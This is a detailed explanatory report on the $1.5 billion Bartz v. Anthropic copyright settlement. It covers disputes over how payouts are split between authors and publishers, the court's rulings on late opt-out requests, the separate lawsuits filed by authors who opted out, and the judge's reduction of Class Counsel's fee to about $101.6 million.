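Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, was on Writer Beware's list of publishers claiming 100 per cent of the payment. It owned about 400 of the listed works outright because it had commissioned them as works for hire, but decided to give its share to the writers, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026).

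Literary agencies were also listed as claimants, some for 15 to 25 per cent of a payment, although agents do not own the books they sell. Several agencies said they had claimed nothing. One agent suspected that publishers had copied the agency's name from the payment clause in its authors' contracts. Ruden had wanted agents to help settle disputes, but the listings led to more of them.

Correcting an error could be difficult. Shelley Powers, an author with several books in the settlement, found seven listed as disputed even though she and her publisher had agreed on the split. The portal did not show her what other claimants had changed, and JND had not given her contact details for all of them. Powers (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Settlement* that JND's chief executive answered all her questions three days after she emailed, and that several of her books then moved out of dispute. She had warned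 JND that she might go to court. Other authors saw their corrections disappear, apparently because JND had to review each one by hand.

### The textbook authors' letter and the November deadline

TAA took these complaints to the judge in a letter docketed on 27 October. Pawlak wrote that about three dozen claimants had asked the association for help, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). Many had missed the first email, which gave them 30 days to act, although Class Counsel had told TAA that they had at least 60. Authors also didn't know how to preserve a claim or get it to the special master.

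Pawlak estimates that education authors make up roughly a quarter of the class. Many of those who contacted her didn't have their old contracts or know whom to reach at the publisher. Albanese reported that Pawlak complained about better-resourced publishers, as Bishop had before approval. Three dozen complaints don't show how common the problem was, but most came from textbook authors, who had the most to negotiate because they had no default split.

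Pawlak asked the judge to make sure that authors did not lose claims over technical mistakes and were told clearly how to reach the special master. Martínez-Olguín had not ruled on the letter when PayAuthors summarised it. Her July order requires the parties to report any significant or recurring complaints from class members, but only after JND has substantially finished distributing the money.

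One publisher, Macmillan, gave way and changed its claim on educational works to 50 per cent, according to TAA's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026). Authors' groups had also asked publishers to give up their claims on out-of-print books, even where the rights had not formally returned to the author, and to use part of their payouts to compensate authors whose unregistered books the settlement excluded.

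On 13 November JND told claimants which of their books it was about to pay for and gave them until 20 November to dispute the percentages. The list reflected only changes submitted by 2 November. JND sent the first payments in the week of 23 November. If any claimant disputed the percentages for a book, nobody was paid for it in that round, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Allocation and Payment Summary Portal*. An author who objected therefore delayed both her own payment and her publisher's, which gave both of them a reason to settle.

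JND planned to turn to the disputed books after Thanksgiving. Claimants could take an unresolved disagreement to the special master, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. TAA's guidance of 18 November said that he would review a dispute only if a claimant asked, and that he did not yet have a final procedure for deciding cases.

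## Requests to leave the settlement after the deadline

Authors could dispute their publisher's share, but those who wanted to leave the settlement had to opt out by 9 February 2026. JND received 350 valid requests by then, covering 1,802 works, or about 0.4 per cent of the Works List. Ten more people asked to leave after the deadline. Martínez-Olguín allowed two of them to do so, the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells, and refused the other eight.

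### What an opt-out costs Anthropic and co-owners

Someone who opts out gives up about $3,127 a book to keep the right to sue. Anthropic saves nothing, because the fund stays at $1.5 billion, and it may have to defend another lawsuit. If the owners of all 1,802 works sued and won, statutory damages would come to $1.35 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work and $270 million at the maximum for wilful infringement. An award of $270 million, equal to 18 per cent of the settlement for 0.4 per cent of the books, is very unlikely, but the possibility helps explain why the company would resist even a few late requests. Accepting them could also have encouraged more, since many of JND's notices had come back undelivered.

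Class members could not use the threat of leaving to bargain for more. Eslinger (2025) reported in *Anthropic Judge Rebuffs Bid For 'Sweeter' Part Of $1.5B Deal* that a Canadian publisher's lawyer had approached Anthropic about better terms. Judge Alsup, who was still presiding over the case, replied that the publisher could opt out but could not "seek a sweeter deal than other class members".

An opt-out removes the whole book, so a publisher can also take its authors out of the settlement, according to the October 2025 version of the notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The rule fits a settlement that pays once per work. If an author could leave while her publisher stayed, Anthropic would pay for the book and still face a lawsuit over the same download.

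According to Writer Beware, Daniel Benjamin Gilbert told his publisher, Wiley, about the infringement and asked it to say within 30 days whether it would pursue a claim. Their contract lets the author sue at his own expense and keep everything he recovers if the publisher does not pursue a claim after such a request. Wiley did not answer in time. It later told him that it had filed a claim in the settlement, but that his opt-out had made the claim moot. Gilbert sued Anthropic in May 2026 and argues that Wiley has no right to any of the proceeds.

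### When a court can forgive a missed deadline

A judge can accept a late opt-out if the class member shows "excusable neglect". The usual test comes from *Pioneer Investment Services v. Brunswick Associates* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court excused creditors who had filed their claims in a bankruptcy 20 days late. The Court held that neglect can include carelessness as well as events beyond a person's control. It told judges to consider all the circumstances, including four factors:

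- the danger of prejudice to the other side
- the length of the delay and its effect on the case
- the reason for the delay, including whether the person could reasonably have avoided it
- whether the person acted in good faith

For late opt-outs, the Ninth Circuit held in *Silber v. Mabon* (1994) that judges should also consider when the class member received the notice, how quickly she then acted, and whether letting her leave would affect the settlement or its finality. Late notice does not automatically excuse her, because the law requires only the best practicable notice, even if some class members never receive it.

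In her final approval order, Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision about Volkswagen's diesel cars as the basis for her power to extend the deadline. She did not go through the *Pioneer* factors one by one, so the facts she mentioned are the best guide to what persuaded her.

### How Esquivel and Castells missed the deadline

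Esquivel wrote *Como agua para chocolate*, published in English as *Like Water for Chocolate*. She and Castells wanted to remove six works from the settlement, and each gave the court a declaration explaining the delay.

Castells declared that he never received the notice and first heard of the case from his aunt. He spoke to a lawyer on 12 February and sent his opt-out request on 16 February, a week late. Martínez-Olguín found that "the delay of a few days" did not justify refusing it.

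Esquivel's request was seven weeks late. The judge found that a friend had told her about the settlement on 10 February, the day after the deadline, and that she too had spoken to a lawyer on 12 February. She then could not submit her request until 30 March because of a stroke.

Esquivel's filing, as quoted by Authors Alliance, gives a later date, about 3 March, but that was when she received the notice itself. Both dates can be right if she heard from the friend three weeks earlier. The judge used the earlier date, which left Esquivel with a longer delay to explain, and still excused it.

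Esquivel also said that she reads Spanish, could not understand the notice and had no Spanish translation. The first page of the October version had a sentence in Spanish giving a telephone number and a website for getting the notice in that language. This weakens her complaint about translation, but by her account she did not have the notice, and so could not have seen that sentence, until after the deadline. Martínez-Olguín listed the language problem among the reasons for excusing her but did not decide whether a Spanish version had been available.

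### Whether the other owners had to agree

Class Counsel provisionally opposed both requests in their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* of 30 April. They argued that Esquivel and Castells had not established whether the other owners of the six works consented to leaving.

According to Authors Alliance, Esquivel replied that the notice let one owner decide for everyone. She was right about the wording, because the October version required a person opting out to give the other owners' names and contact details but not to get their agreement. She would not have needed anyone's permission to opt out on 8 February.

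Class Counsel's concern was still reasonable. Every publisher faced the risk that an author would withdraw a book before the deadline, but once it had passed, a publisher that had filed a claim could expect to be paid. A judge deciding whether to forgive a delay can consider the harm to such a publisher without letting the publisher veto the request. The amount at stake was modest, since the publishers' half for six works would be about $9,400 at $3,127 a work and an even split. Martínez-Olguín granted the requests without discussing consent or identifying the other owners.

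Anthropic also opposed the requests, but Class Counsel's draft did not give the company's reasons. The judge had invited a two-page brief from Anthropic on late opt-outs, but her ruling does not describe any argument from the company about Esquivel or Castells. She did raise the finality of the settlement, the concern a defendant would be most likely to have, when she refused the lawyer Donald Passman's request.

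### Why Passman and seven others had to stay

On 30 June, more than six weeks after the hearing, Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, asked to leave the settlement. JND had mailed him the long notice on 1 December 2025, a reminder postcard on 9 March and a further notice on 29 April for owners who had not filed a claim. None was returned, and the address matched the one on his California State Bar profile.

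| | Castells | Esquivel | Passman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Said he never received it | Said it arrived about 3 March | Posted to him on 1 December |
| Knew of the settlement | Between 10 and 12 February | 10 February | By 17 April at the latest |
| Asked to leave | 16 February | 30 March | 30 June |
| Days after the deadline | 7 | 49 | 141 |
| Days after learning of it | 6 at most | 48 | At least 74 |
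| Ruling | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

Only the December mailing could have helped Passman meet the deadline, because JND sent the other two after it had passed. The evidence of his later delay was more damaging. He had asked his publisher about the settlement on 17 April, and a stamp on his copy of the last notice showed that it had arrived on 13 May. Martínez-Olguín found that waiting until 30 June was not excusable neglect and wrote that a request made months after the deadline would "undermine the finality of the settlement".

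The contrast with Castells therefore depends as much on speed as on notice. Even if the December letter had never arrived, Passman would have had to explain why he waited more than ten weeks after contacting his publisher. Castells acted within days of hearing about the case, before Class Counsel had asked for final approval. Esquivel waited nearly seven weeks after hearing about it, but her stroke explained the delay.

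The judge denied the other seven requests in one sentence, finding that nobody had shown excusable neglect. Three were among the five late requests that JND had recorded by 19 March, and four came afterwards. That count is correct only if Esquivel's request was one of the five, but the judge dated it to 30 March.

Class Counsel had written in April that, apart from Esquivel and Castells, none of the late requesters had shown excusable neglect or asked the court to accept a late opt-out. Esquivel and Castells had a lawyer who presented their reasons to the judge. Some of the others may also have had good reasons, but sending JND a late form did not present them to the court. The settlement binds all seven and Passman.

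### Lawsuits by those who left

By mid-July 2026, about a third of those who had opted out had sued Anthropic separately, according to Writer Beware. The journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued first, on 22 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported that they accused Anthropic and five other AI companies of training models on pirated copies of their books. They chose not to bring a class action because they wanted juries to set damages for each work and thought class settlements resolved valuable claims too cheaply.

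ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm, recruited authors for these cases with social media advertisements, which Writer Beware's *Predatory Opt-Outs* (2025) criticised. ClaimsHero's partner firms, Stris & Maher and Freedman Normand Friedland, handle the litigation. In emails sent between February and April, ClaimsHero wrote that more than 1,000 authors and publishers had signed up for a possible case. Only 350 valid opt-outs reached JND on time, so many of those who signed up probably cannot sue Anthropic over books on the Works List. They may still have claims over unlisted books or against other companies.

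The same two firms filed complaints against Anthropic for two publishers, Cognella (2026) on 4 May and Chicken Soup for the Soul (2026) on 7 May. On 13 May, the day before the approval hearing, they sued on behalf of a group that includes the novelists Dave Eggers and Vendela Vida. Brittain confirmed the lawsuit in Reuters and wrote that the group had more than 25 writers who had opted out. *Angie Cruz v. Anthropic filed on eve of final approval hearing* (2026), from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, lists 28 plaintiffs, led by the novelist Angie Cruz.

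Cruz's group wants a trial on statutory damages and a permanent injunction. Their complaint relies partly on the theory of market dilution, that AI-generated books can harm authors by competing with their books even when the new text copies nothing. Alsup rejected that theory in the *Bartz* case. Judge Vince Chhabria endorsed it in a lawsuit against Meta, but his comments were not binding because the plaintiffs there had not produced evidence of such harm. Cruz's group therefore has a better-established legal basis for seeking piracy damages than for seeking an order restricting Claude.

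The largest suit is *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, which 100 authors, estates and publishers filed in June over nearly 500 works. They also sued Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its cofounder Benjamin Mann, alleging that the two men personally handled the downloads. They claim that Anthropic uploaded pirated books to other users while downloading them. They seek ordinary statutory damages plus up to $25,000 per violation under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and each plaintiff demands a separate jury trial.

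The press release for the suit, EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026), described every plaintiff as having already opted out, but some still needed Martínez-Olguín's permission to do so. Esquivel and Castells are both plaintiffs, according to Writer Beware, so her July ruling kept them in the case. If she had refused, the settlement would have released their claims over the downloading of the six works.

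Anthropic has tried to bring the scattered cases together. In a notice of related cases, Anthropic (2026) told the court that it had asked to separate the claims against it from those against seven other companies in two of the suits. It said it would then seek to link the claims against it to *Bartz*. By mid-July the court had removed most of the other companies from Carreyrou's case and consolidated it with other copyright suits against Anthropic.

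Outlook Business' *A US federal judge granted final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement* reported that the opt-out lawsuits were still pending after the July approval. Anthropic argues that the three-year limit for copyright claims bars an amended complaint from one group of authors who opted out, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

A class action normally pauses the time limit for its members to sue, which should help these plaintiffs with claims over the downloads. The pause may not cover claims the class action never raised. *Bartz* concerned the right to reproduce a book, so claims that Anthropic distributed books by uploading them are more likely to be too late.

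## The lawyers' fee request

The judge sets the lawyers' fee, which comes out of the settlement fund and reduces what the owners of the books receive. Class Counsel asked for $300 million in December 2025 and lowered the request to $187.5 million in March 2026. In July, Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101,561,111.

### A share of the fund or pay for hours

A judge can award class lawyers a percentage of the money they recover for the class. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually start from a benchmark of 25 per cent and adjust it for factors such as exceptional results or unusual risk. A percentage fee gives lawyers a reason to hold out for a larger settlement. At 12.5 per cent, they would earn another $12.5 million for each additional $100 million recovered.

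The other method starts from the lodestar, which is the lawyers' reasonable hours multiplied by reasonable hourly rates. The judge can then apply a multiplier to reward a good result or compensate for the risk of working for nothing. A firm with a lodestar of $10 million and a multiplier of two gets $20 million. This keeps the fee in proportion to the work, but a firm that takes longer gets more.

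Judges can use either the percentage method or the lodestar method, and the Ninth Circuit encourages them to check the result against the other. Dividing a percentage fee by the lodestar gives the implied multiplier.

The 25 per cent benchmark is of little use for a very large fund because a fund can grow much faster than the work needed to win it. A brief on fair use takes about as long to write for 5,000 books as for 482,460. Here, 25 per cent would have been $375 million, or 13.8 times the value of Class Counsel's time (the lodestar). In *Bluetooth Headset* (2011), the Ninth Circuit told judges to lower the percentage or use the lodestar if 25 per cent of a "megafund" (generally a fund above $100 million) would give the lawyers windfall profits for their hours. In *Optical Disk Drive* (2020), the same court repeated that the benchmark may be "of little assistance" in such cases, but it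 did not require the percentage to fall as the fund grows.

### From 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent

| Stage | Share of $1.5 billion | Amount | Multiple of Class Counsel's lodestar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in the settlement agreement and the notice | 25% | $375 million | 13.8 |
| Request of December 2025, total | 20% | $300 million | 11.1 |
| Class Counsel's own part of that request | 15% | $225 million | 8.3 |
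| Revised request of March 2026 | 12.5% | $187.5 million | 6.92 |
| Award of July 2026 | 6.8% | $101.6 million | 3.75 |

Class Counsel's December request for 20 per cent included 15 per cent for themselves and 5 per cent, or $75 million, for three firms that the court had not appointed: Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, Edelson, and Oppenheim + Zebrak. Some accounts of the case mention a request for 15 per cent, but Class Counsel never filed one between their requests for 20 per cent and 12.5 per cent. A class member named Miles also proposed 15 per cent, which may have added to the confusion.

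This split makes the March reduction less generous than it looks. The total fell by $112.5 million, but $75 million of that was the other firms' share. Class Counsel cut their own request by $37.5 million, or one-sixth.

Anthropic opposed the December request, as the settlement agreement allowed. It argued that the recovery was large because so many books were pirated, and that the $75 million for the other firms was far too high, according to Law360's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*. Class Counsel replied that Anthropic's lawyers also defend other AI companies and want to discourage good firms from suing them. Class Counsel may well be right about the motive, since Anthropic could not get any of the money back, but that does not answer the objection.

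### The firms that no judge had appointed

Alsup addressed the fee request on 23 December 2025, a few days before he left the bench. He left the decision to his successor but wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025) that he wanted to "set the record straight". He had appointed only Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey to represent the class, leaving out Cowan DeBaets, which the two firms had listed in a footnote as additional counsel when they asked him to certify the class.

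Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak joined the case as "Publishers' Coordination Counsel" on 11 August 2025 (Publishers Weekly, 2025), two weeks before the parties agreed to settle. Both firms signed the settlement agreement, but Alsup still did not know on whose behalf. Class Counsel's first draft of the long notice named six firms under the heading "The Lawyers Representing You". After Alsup objected, Class Counsel removed all but the two appointed firms.

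Alsup had also warned at the hearing on 8 September 2025 that lawyers other than Class Counsel would get "not one penny" from the fund. Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey asked to raise the matter again later. Alsup answered that the other firms were working at their own risk and would "probably never" be paid from the fund. Later that month he asked whether anyone was paying the lawyers in the case. Class Counsel replied that the lawyers would receive only what the court awarded. They did not mention a plan to divide the award by percentages, which Alsup discovered in the December request.

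He had several objections to paying the three firms:

- Class Counsel could and should have done most of the work themselves.
- He had never checked the firms for conflicts of interest.
- Publishers who would normally pay their own lawyers would get that help at the expense of the whole class.
- The notice had not told class members that other firms would ask for a share.

Alsup also saw a "genuine danger" that Class Counsel had promised the firms inflated fees for persuading publishers and authors not to opt out, though he had no evidence of such a bargain. Class Counsel had a motive, because Anthropic could have cancelled the settlement if too many class members had opted out. Alsup ordered every firm seeking money to declare by 30 December any agreement or proposal to share fees, and any arrangement that would give some class members a better recovery than others. He also recommended more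 time for opting out so that authors could read the answers, and Class Counsel then asked for the first extension of the January deadline.

All the firms declared that they had no agreement to share fees with any party or absent class member, according to Class Counsel's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys' Fees* (2026). If that is correct, it removes the most serious suspicion, but it does not affect Alsup's complaint that the request was misleading. Class Counsel had described the request as a 20 per cent fee for themselves with a multiplier of 9.32. Alsup calculated from the attached declarations that Class Counsel's own multiplier was about 8, while those for the other firms were about 11, 14 and 96, the last of which would have paid $96,000 for an hour billed at $1,000.

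The declarations also included a plan to pay $137,431.40 to two other firms, Archstone Law Group and Slarskey, for work they did while the Textbook and Academic Authors Association employed them.

Alsup opposed any payment to the unappointed firms, even out of Class Counsel's own fee. He thought a $225 million fee for Class Counsel "would bust all belief", because the size of the recovery owed far more to the size of the class than to their efforts.

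In March, Class Counsel stopped asking for the $75 million but defended the firms' work. They wrote that Cowan DeBaets had advised on fair use and copyright ownership before Alsup certified the class, and had later helped with the Works List and the plan for dividing payments. The publishers' firms, they wrote, had prepared publisher witnesses for trial and helped secure the settlement. Class Counsel also corrected Alsup's statement that Cowan DeBaets did not appear in the case until the day before the first settlement hearing. The court had admitted one of the firm's partners, Scott Sholder, in September 2024.

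Martínez-Olguín refused the firms any fee in a two-sentence footnote, "for the reasons previously explained" in Alsup's memorandum. She did not discuss Class Counsel's correction or their argument that lawyers outside the appointed firms can earn a fee by benefiting the class. The argument has some support, because the Ninth Circuit accepted in a 2019 Volkswagen decision that courts can award fees to such lawyers.

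### The class members who objected

The July order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists eight people who had raised the issue of the fee but wanted different things: Golomski, Werner, Sappington, Bond, Story, Sills, Smith and Miles.

Sappington and Sills assumed that the lawyers would take the full 25 per cent stated in the notice. Sappington wanted to cut the fee by 98.8 per cent, the percentage by which he thought the settlement fell short of the maximum damages. The lawyers would have received $4.5 million, about a sixth of the value of their time. Class Counsel called Miles's objection moot because by then they were asking for less than 15 per cent.

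Story's objection came closest to the judge's eventual reasoning. Story wrote that the fee was "disconnected from actual workload requirements" and that the hourly pay it implied was too high. Class Counsel answered that the Ninth Circuit favours percentage fees because they give lawyers the same incentive as the class. But that court also tells judges to consider the hours worked when the fund is very large.

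The others had narrower complaints:

- Werner wanted a lower fee because the settlement papers did not explain electronic filing.
- Golomski challenged the reserve for future expenses.
- Smith thought the lawyers should forfeit their expenses if the Works List contained errors.
- Bond worried about when the lawyers would be paid.

Class Counsel treated the small number of objections as a sign that class members approved of the fee. They argued that publishers and universities have their own lawyers and would have complained about an unreasonable fee. Silence from these institutions is better evidence than silence from individual authors, who had little reason to study a fee motion. But a publisher with a few hundred books would have gained only a modest sum from a lower fee and might have preferred not to delay its payment.

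Martínez-Olguín overruled all eight objections "in light of the reduced award". Quoting another judge, she added that the objections showed a lack of appreciation for the economics of class actions. That is harsh on Story, since the judge had just cut the request by 46 per cent for being out of proportion to the hours.

### Class Counsel's case for 12.5 per cent

Class Counsel justified their fee request mainly by the result. They had won the largest copyright class settlement in history, and they quoted Alsup as saying, "I don't see how you could get a better deal".

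Class Counsel also disputed that the size of the class was just luck. Their first complaint was about Books3, a much smaller collection. Anthropic had tried to limit the evidence it handed over to material about its commercially released models, and it produced the LibGen and PiLiMi files only after Class Counsel went to court for them. Without that work there might have been no class, since Alsup later refused to certify one for Books3. This is a good reason to pay them well, but it does not justify a fee that rises in proportion to the number of books. Once they had the files, a list of 480,000 works did not take four times as much legal work as a list of 120,000 would have.

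Class Counsel also faced real risk. No court had certified a copyright class against an AI company before. Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in a similar case about pirated books. Class Counsel had also agreed to advance up to $15 million for notice and administration, which they might not have recovered if the judge had rejected the settlement.

Finally, they compared their 12.5 per cent request with much higher percentages awarded in other very large settlements. Their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* listed awards of 33.3 per cent of $1.51 billion in a case about Syngenta's genetically modified corn, 24.7 per cent of $1.575 billion in a securities case against Household International, and about 23.5 per cent of $2.67 billion in an antitrust case against Blue Cross Blue Shield.

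The comparison changes once the lawyers' time is included.

| Case | Fund | Lawyers' share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| College athletes' pay (2025) | $1.976 billion | 20% | 3.3 or 3.4 |
| Facebook user profiles (2023) | $725 million | 25% | 1.99 |
| High-tech employees (2015) | $415 million | 9.8% | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, as requested | $1.5 billion | 12.5% | 6.92 |
| Anthropic, as awarded | $1.5 billion | 6.8% | 3.75 |

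The Facebook lawyers received about $181 million, close to what Class Counsel requested, but that was 1.99 times the value of their time, which was about $91 million. Class Counsel's time was worth $27 million, including work they had not yet done. A percentage from another case is a poor guide unless the lawyers put in a similar amount of work.

Class Counsel found courts that had approved higher multipliers than theirs. A judge in Massachusetts approved about 8.3 in a case over drug prices, and one in Pennsylvania approved 15.6 in an antitrust case. The funds in those cases were much smaller, at $350 million and $100 million, and neither court is in the Ninth Circuit.

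### The questions in May

In May, the judge asked for the three best Ninth Circuit cases and a justification of the multiplier. According to Authors Alliance, Class Counsel pointed to the claims rate, the result for the class, their work on the Works List and in uncovering the piracy, and the difficulty of litigating in an untested area of law.

These are reasons for a high multiplier, but she had asked for precedents. One of the best they had from California was *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo* (2015), in which Alsup himself had given Lieff Cabraser a multiplier of 5.5. The same multiplier would have produced only $149 million here. The case was also easy to distinguish, because the lawyers had taken it through a trial and two appeals.

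The college athletes' case hurt Class Counsel's fee request more than it helped. Class Counsel had called it perhaps the closest comparison, and the judge there had awarded 20 per cent without checking the lawyers' hours. But at the hearing, Class Counsel told Martínez-Olguín that the multiplier in that case was 3.3 or 3.4, about half of what they wanted. In July she cited that figure to show that a multiplier of 3.75 was in line.

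### How the judge reached $101,561,111

Martínez-Olguín found that a percentage fee would be a windfall given the hours worked and the size of the fund, so she used the lodestar method. She accepted all the hours the two firms reported.

| | Worked by 1 December 2025 | Projected to February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Susman Godfrey | 9,342 | 5,356 |
| Lieff Cabraser | 13,149 | 6,535 |
| **Both firms** | **22,490.6** | **11,891** |

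Together these come to 34,381.6 hours. The firms charged between $550 and $2,250 an hour, and the judge found these rates normal for the district. The total lodestar was $27,082,963, an average of about $788 an hour. The rest is simple arithmetic:

- **Request:** $187,500,000 ÷ $27,082,963 = 6.92
- **Award:** $27,082,963 × 3.75 = $101,561,111
- **Share of the fund:** $101,561,111 ÷ $1,500,000,000 = 6.8 per cent

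She considered a multiplier of 6.92 far outside the range that courts in the Ninth Circuit had allowed for very large funds, citing the Facebook and high-tech cases. The high-tech case was especially similar. Judge Lucy Koh had found a requested multiplier of 4.8 "simply too high for a settlement of this size", switched to the lodestar method and allowed 2.5. Class Counsel had argued that the high-tech case was different because it followed a Justice Department investigation and the lawyers in it had already received $5 million from earlier settlements.

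To choose her own multiplier, Martínez-Olguín considered the factors from *Bluetooth*: the quality of the lawyers' work, the benefit to the class, the difficulty of the issues and the risk of not being paid. All of them favoured Class Counsel. She chose 3.75, citing an observation that multipliers in the circuit generally run from one to four. She did not explain why she chose 3.75 over 3, which would have produced a fee of $81 million, or 4, which would have produced $108 million.

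As a final check, she found 6.8 per cent reasonable because it fell within the range of fees listed in *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (2002), an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, which ran from 2.8 to 40 per cent. That range is too wide to confirm much, since it also includes 12.5 per cent.

### Counting only the work already done

The 3.75 multiplier depends on including work the lawyers had not yet done when they made the estimate. At the May hearing, Class Counsel put their lodestar so far at about $22 million. That amount covers more than the 22,490.6 hours in the July order, because they worked another 5,138.5 hours between 1 December and 15 March alone. Valuing only the hours up to December at the average rate gives an even lower lodestar.

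| Work counted | Lodestar | Multiplier requested | Multiplier awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work, including projections | $27.1 million | 6.92 | 3.75 |
| Work done by the May hearing | about $22 million | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| Work done by 1 December 2025 | about $17.7 million | 10.6 | 5.7 |

The award's multiplier was therefore above the usual range of one to four when calculated only on the work completed by May. If the judge had applied a multiplier of 3.75 to that work alone, the fee would have been $82.5 million, about $19 million less.

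There is a good case for paying for the later hours, because Class Counsel had to help thousands of authors with claims and disputes. Other judges have counted future work too, including the judge in the Facebook case. It is harder to justify paying 3.75 times the normal rate for those hours. A multiplier partly compensates lawyers for the risk of getting nothing, and most of that risk ended when the judge approved the settlement. She did not consider a lower multiplier for work after approval.

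The projection was probably not inflated, since Class Counsel worked 43 per cent of the projected hours in the first three and a half months of a roughly fifteen-month period.

### Whether the lodestar punishes efficient lawyers

Class Counsel argued that they deserved a higher multiplier because they had worked efficiently. Their expert, the law professor William Rubenstein, counted more than 20 depositions, 17 motions to compel evidence, and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. He concluded in *Declaration of Prof. William B. Rubenstein* (2025) that they had done this work with "admirable efficiency".

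If the two firms had spent twice as many hours on the same settlement at the same rates, their lodestar would have been $54.2 million. Their request for $187.5 million would then have had a multiplier of 3.46, lower than the one the judge allowed, so they might have received the full amount.

Martínez-Olguín answered in a footnote that a class should expect efficient work and a thorough search for evidence from any adequate lawyer, and that these did not make a percentage fee less of a windfall. She also quoted a 2017 ruling in the Volkswagen diesel case, where the judge reasoned that a multiplier above one rewards lawyers for settling quickly and makes up for the hours they saved.

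This is only a partial answer, because a multiplier makes up for the saved hours only if efficient firms can get a higher one than slow firms, and the usual limit of about four leaves little room for that. But the penalty was mild in this case. The award comes to $2,954 per hour worked or projected, which is more than the firms' most expensive lawyer charges. The prospect of earning only that much seems very unlikely to make lawyers work slowly on purpose or turn down a case like this one.

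### The 10 per cent held back

The judge withheld 10 per cent of the fee, or about $10.2 million, until the parties file a final accounting of the payments to class members. Class Counsel had offered this arrangement. The delay gives them a reason to complete the distribution.

She can also keep back some or all of the 10 per cent holdback if Class Counsel's actual time, at 2025 rates, came to less than $27,082,963. Class Counsel must report in the final accounting whether it did.

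The holdback protects the class against a moderate overestimate of the lodestar. At a multiplier of 3.75, it covers a shortfall of up to $2.7 million. If Class Counsel had stopped work after the May hearing, they would have been overpaid by about $19 million, and the holdback would have let the judge recover only about half. A shortfall that large is unlikely, given how fast they were using up the projected hours.

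Class Counsel receive the fee in stages as Anthropic pays into the fund. By September Anthropic had paid 70 per cent of the $1.5 billion, so Class Counsel calculated that about $71.1 million of the fee was due with the first distribution. After the 10 per cent holdback, they expected to receive just under $64 million.

### The appeals over fees

Class Counsel did not appeal the cut, but all three unappointed firms appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak filed together just before the 19 August 2026 deadline, and Cowan DeBaets filed separately. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak are contesting the order that excluded them from the fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

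Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, pointed out that the firms said they intended to focus on the fee order, but their notice formally appealed against the whole judgment of 20 July and the earlier orders behind it. An appeal against the settlement itself could have delayed every author's payment. Mealey's, in *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026), described both appeals as challenging only the fees. Class Counsel and Anthropic agreed with that reading, and the appeals did not delay payment. Chat GPT Is Eating the World had reached the same conclusion from the settlement agreement in *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award*.

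The firms' best legal argument is probably that lawyers who benefit a class can be paid even if no judge appointed them, an argument Class Counsel preserved for them in March. They can also point out that Martínez-Olguín rejected their claim in a footnote, relying on a memorandum with a factual error about when Cowan DeBaets first appeared. But trial judges have wide discretion over fees, and Alsup had told the firms in open court that they were working at their own risk. Most of his reasons do not depend on when Cowan DeBaets appeared.

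Even if they win, the Ninth Circuit could send the question back to Martínez-Olguín, who could then base the award on their hours and give them much less than $75 million. If they got the full $75 million from the fund, it would cost the class about $167 for each of the 449,731 claimed books. Class Counsel told the court that Anthropic's last instalment of $450 million would more than cover any reserve needed for the appeals.

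No class member appealed in time. Stacy Werner, who had objected to the fee and other parts of the settlement, posted a request to appeal or join an appeal on 25 August, six days after the deadline. Class Counsel asked the judge to deny it. In their 2 September report, they listed the two fee appeals as the only ones filed. The Ninth Circuit had not yet decided either appeal.

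## Expenses, awards to the named authors and what was left for each book

Besides their fee, Class Counsel asked for $21.3 million from the fund. Almost $3 million was to repay what they had spent on the lawsuit, $18.22 million was for future costs, and $150,000 was for the three named authors. Judge Martínez-Olguín allowed $20.9 million but required the lawyers to ask her before spending the money for future costs.

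### The lawyers' expenses and the refused $340,000

Lawyers who win money for a class can recover their reasonable out-of-pocket costs as well as a fee. Class Counsel listed $2,975,197.46 for experts, mediation, legal research, document hosting and similar items. This included $340,000 paid into a shared litigation fund by lawyers the court had not appointed. The judge refused the $340,000 and approved the remaining $2,635,197.46.

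In the July order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that the approved expenses were of a kind lawyers normally bill to paying clients, but she did not explain why the $340,000 was different. Refusing to repay it is consistent with her decision to give the unappointed firms no fee, but the case for repaying an expense is stronger. Alsup had objected to their fee mainly because Class Counsel could have done most of the work themselves, but Class Counsel would still have had to pay the experts. If the $340,000 was spent on the same things as the rest of the litigation fund, the class benefited from it for free, saving about 77 cents a book.

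### The $18.22 million reserve

After approval, JND still has to answer claimants, help resolve disputes and send several rounds of payments. It estimated its expenses at about $15 million. Most of the remaining $3.2 million was for the special master and other costs of finishing the settlement.

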